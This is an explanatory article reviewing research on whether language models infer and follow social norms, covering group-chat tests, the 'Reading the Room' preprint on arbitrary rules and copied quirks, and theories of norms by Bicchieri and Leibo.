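Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 could evidently work out most of the rules, but often didn't apply them unless the prompt hinted that a rule might apply. With only 38 chats, the scores are uncertain. For example, the 95 per cent interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the hint runs from 71 to 95 per cent. During development, the researchers also tried a prompt telling models to find similar earlier messages and imitate the replies. This could bring scores close to the maximum, but they left it out of the results because models no longer had to notice that a rule might apply.

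A low score doesn't prove that a model missed the rule. The model may detect that a group never comforts anyone and still write a comforting reply, because its training favours kindness. A person might do the same. The scoring was also somewhat strict. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the replies, including its own. A person who checked 100 of them counted 38 as following the rule, while Gemini had counted 29. Neither preprint compares the models with human newcomers, who might also overlook two or three examples in a chat of about 27 messages.

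### Arbitrary rules and a group that won't explain

In *Reading the Room*, a preprint from October 2026, Wynn and colleagues used rules that a model was unlikely to have met in training. They chose 48, such as including a tick, using the word "true" exactly twice, or writing "drendal" instead of "and". A newcomer joined two established members to discuss difficult multiple-choice questions:

1. The newcomer and the two members each answer a question and give their reasons.
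2. The members check whether the newcomer's latest message follows the rule.
3. If it does, they share their answers and reasons. If it doesn't, they reply only "No response."
4. The newcomer revises its answer, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for three rounds.

The newcomer was a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and the members ran on GPT-5 nano. The newcomer answered more questions correctly when it could see the members' reasoning, which gave it an incentive to learn the rule. Over 50 questions, it mostly watched at first, then took part more often.

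A newcomer with only a record of its last ten discussions hardly ever followed the rule, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet. They therefore added a component that edited the newcomer's message before the others saw it, and tried four designs:

- *Direct Edit* shows a model past conversations and asks it to make the new message consistent with them.
- *Infer + Edit* has the model state the rule in a sentence or two and then apply it.
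- *Contrastive* compares the members' messages with the newcomer's rejected ones.
- *Theory of Mind* estimates what each member believes the rule is and how strongly that member enforces it, then combines these estimates into one rule.

The simplest design, Direct Edit, worked best overall, following the rule about 61 per cent of the time. Infer + Edit scored 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B but only 12 per cent with GPT-5 nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B.

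These scores combine the ability to infer a rule with the ability to follow it. On average, the systems followed rules that required inserting a symbol or phrase 61 per cent of the time, but rules that required an exact count only 17 per cent of the time. A model could infer that it should use "true" exactly twice and still miscount. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a rule to begin with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but an otherwise identical rule to begin with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time. The instructions for the Contrastive design also required plain text without special characters when editing a message, although about a third of the 48 rules required a symbol or emoji, which may explain some of that design's failures. Stating each rule outright and measuring how often the models follow it would show how much of the difficulty lies in inference.

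### Copying quirks along with the rule

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members quirks that the group didn't enforce. In one test the rule was to include a lightning bolt, while the quirks were a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind design's description of the rule required all four. In general, systems that followed the rule better also copied more quirks. The two designs that took refusals into account copied somewhat fewer.

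Many systems were recorded copying quirks more often than following the rule, partly because the researchers counted a copy whenever the newcomer adopted any of the quirks. A system that independently copies each feature it sees 40 per cent of the time would follow the one real rule 40 per cent of the time, but would copy at least one of three quirks 78 per cent of the time. It would appear to prefer the quirks even though it treats all four features alike. That would still support the researchers' main point that the systems didn't separate the rule from the quirks.

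Copying everything can also be sensible when it has no downside, since a newcomer who can't tell which of four features will get an answer may as well use them all. The researchers therefore introduced lengthy quirks, such as opening with a 14-line sonnet, and limited the newcomer to 200 words. The models were told about the limit, so a selective learner should have dropped the sonnet and kept the rule. Instead, both accuracy and rule-following fell steeply for nearly every design and model. With Gemma 4 31B, each fell by more than half.

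Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence that the models imitate indiscriminately, unlike children, who copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside. Indiscriminate imitation is probably part of the explanation. But a sonnet in the members' messages also makes a single symbol harder to spot, which could reduce rule-following even in a selective learner. Repeating the test with the same sonnets but no word limit would help separate the two effects.

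### Whether models recognise what a group enforces

The written descriptions give the best support for the researchers' claim that models imitate without recognising what a group enforces. The conversations contained evidence that could rule out a quirk as a requirement. If one member used a star, the other didn't, and they still answered each other, the star couldn't be compulsory. The Theory of Mind design even had instructions to look for what every member did and the newcomer didn't. It identified the lightning bolt correctly but failed to exclude the quirks.

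The results from the group chats are more favourable to the models. Claude Opus 4.7 usually changed course after a sanction, and Claude Fable 5 followed most rules once it had a hint. But the chats tested one rule at a time and didn't measure whether models also copied habits that nobody enforced. A model that copied everything it saw could have done well, so the results show that some models adapt to a group, but not that they can tell its rules from its habits.

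The claim is also broader than its evidence. The tests used one small newcomer, one set of questions and a group whose rule never changed. Gemma 4 31B performed best in the four designs, but results might differ for the models that did best in the chats. Wynn and colleagues argue that the gap isn't due to scale alone, yet Gemma 4 31B followed the rules about 69 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as the two smaller models. It also copied heavily, which suggests that a larger model may learn more of what it sees without becoming more selective.

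In some ways, though, the test was easier than real life. The members consistently refused to answer after a breach, and the newcomer could see everyone whose behaviour mattered. Real groups often don't meet these conditions for reliable inference. The most useful next test would add unenforced quirks to the group chats and use the models that benefited most from the hint.

### Conduct or normative expectations

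Most of these tests measure what a model does, not whether it can identify a normative expectation. Abrams and colleagues mention both of Bicchieri's kinds of expectation but score which object a model selects. The tests using taarof scenes and group chats also score conduct. In *LoSoNA*, nobody reacts to the model's reply, so what the researchers call a norm might equally be a shared habit. A model can pass by continuing the pattern, just as the office newcomer can stay until ten to seven every evening without knowing whether anyone would mind if they left earlier.

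*Reading the Room* comes closer, because members respond differently when the newcomer breaks the rule. However, its unenforced quirks belong to individual members. A habit that everyone shares and nobody enforces, such as staying late for the seven o'clock train, would be harder to recognise. The newcomer would have to skip the habit once and see whether the others still answered.

Wynn and colleagues also added a step that estimated what each member believed about the newcomer, including whether the newcomer seemed to be complying. This didn't clearly help Qwen3 8B. With six rules, rule-following rose only from 20.0 to 21.1 per cent, a difference too small to mean much in a test of that size.

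The research closest to Bicchieri's concept of social norms includes a preprint she co-wrote, *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026). It uses a set of social situations called NormReact to test what models expect to happen after someone breaks a norm. It focuses on metanorms, the norms about how people should respond to a breach. Human participants rated 78 per cent of the situations as socially inappropriate and 73 per cent as morally wrong, and described how people would react and how they ought to. Anger, disgust and contempt were more common towards strangers (65 per cent) than towards people with close ties (47 per cent).

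Participants expected people to gossip about the person who broke the norm, but didn't think they should. *Beyond Right and Wrong* suggests that people recognise that gossip helps maintain norms but regard it as illegitimate. A language model has to predict both the gossip and the disapproval of it to show that it can separate what people do from what they think people ought to do.

A model that accurately predicts people's opinions may still get their normative expectations wrong, because people can misjudge what others in their group think. The Saudi husbands, for example, underestimated how many of the others agreed that women should be free to work outside the home. An accurate model would predict strong support when asked for the men's own opinions and weaker support when asked what they thought the other men believed. Since that study may be in a model's training data, researchers would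 need to test the model on a group whose answers are unpublished.

They could also vary how people react to a breach. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), a March preprint, includes scenes in which someone scolds both the person who broke a norm and the bystanders who didn't object. A good reader of norms should infer that somebody expects others to enforce the rule, but not that the bystanders privately support it, because they may enforce it next time only to avoid another scolding.

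### A rival theory of appropriateness

Whether conduct is enough depends partly on what a norm is. In the preprint *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues argue that people behave appropriately by completing patterns. People in effect ask what a person like them does in a situation like this, and answer from past experience. The group's approval and disapproval determine which answers count as appropriate. Leibo and colleagues developed the theory further in *A theory of appropriateness that accounts for norms of rationality* (2026).

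On this theory, a model that reliably produces what a group approves of has much of the ability that matters, even if it can't report anyone's expectations. On Bicchieri's theory, the model may have learned the norm only superficially, because it might not be able to identify what would make people stop following it.

The theory may also help explain why models do better with widely discussed norms than with local ones. Leibo and colleagues think the most common sanction is probably expressing a view about how people in some role should behave, even if nobody in that role hears it. Newspapers, novels and online discussions are full of such remarks, so a model can learn from many sanctions in its training text. It can't learn a small office's rules this way if people there enforce them only with cold looks.

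The two theories can suggest different predictions when people's expectations change before their conduct does. Suppose an anonymous poll has just convinced the office that hardly anyone thinks people ought to stay late, but nobody has left early yet. Bicchieri's theory predicts that those who stayed only because of the norm will no longer prefer to stay. Someone who extrapolated from earlier evenings would predict that everyone will stay late again. But a person or model that had come across similar cases might recognise a pattern in which a practice collapses once people learn that nobody supports it. A correct forecast would therefore show that a model can use information about expectations, but not which theory explains how it does so.
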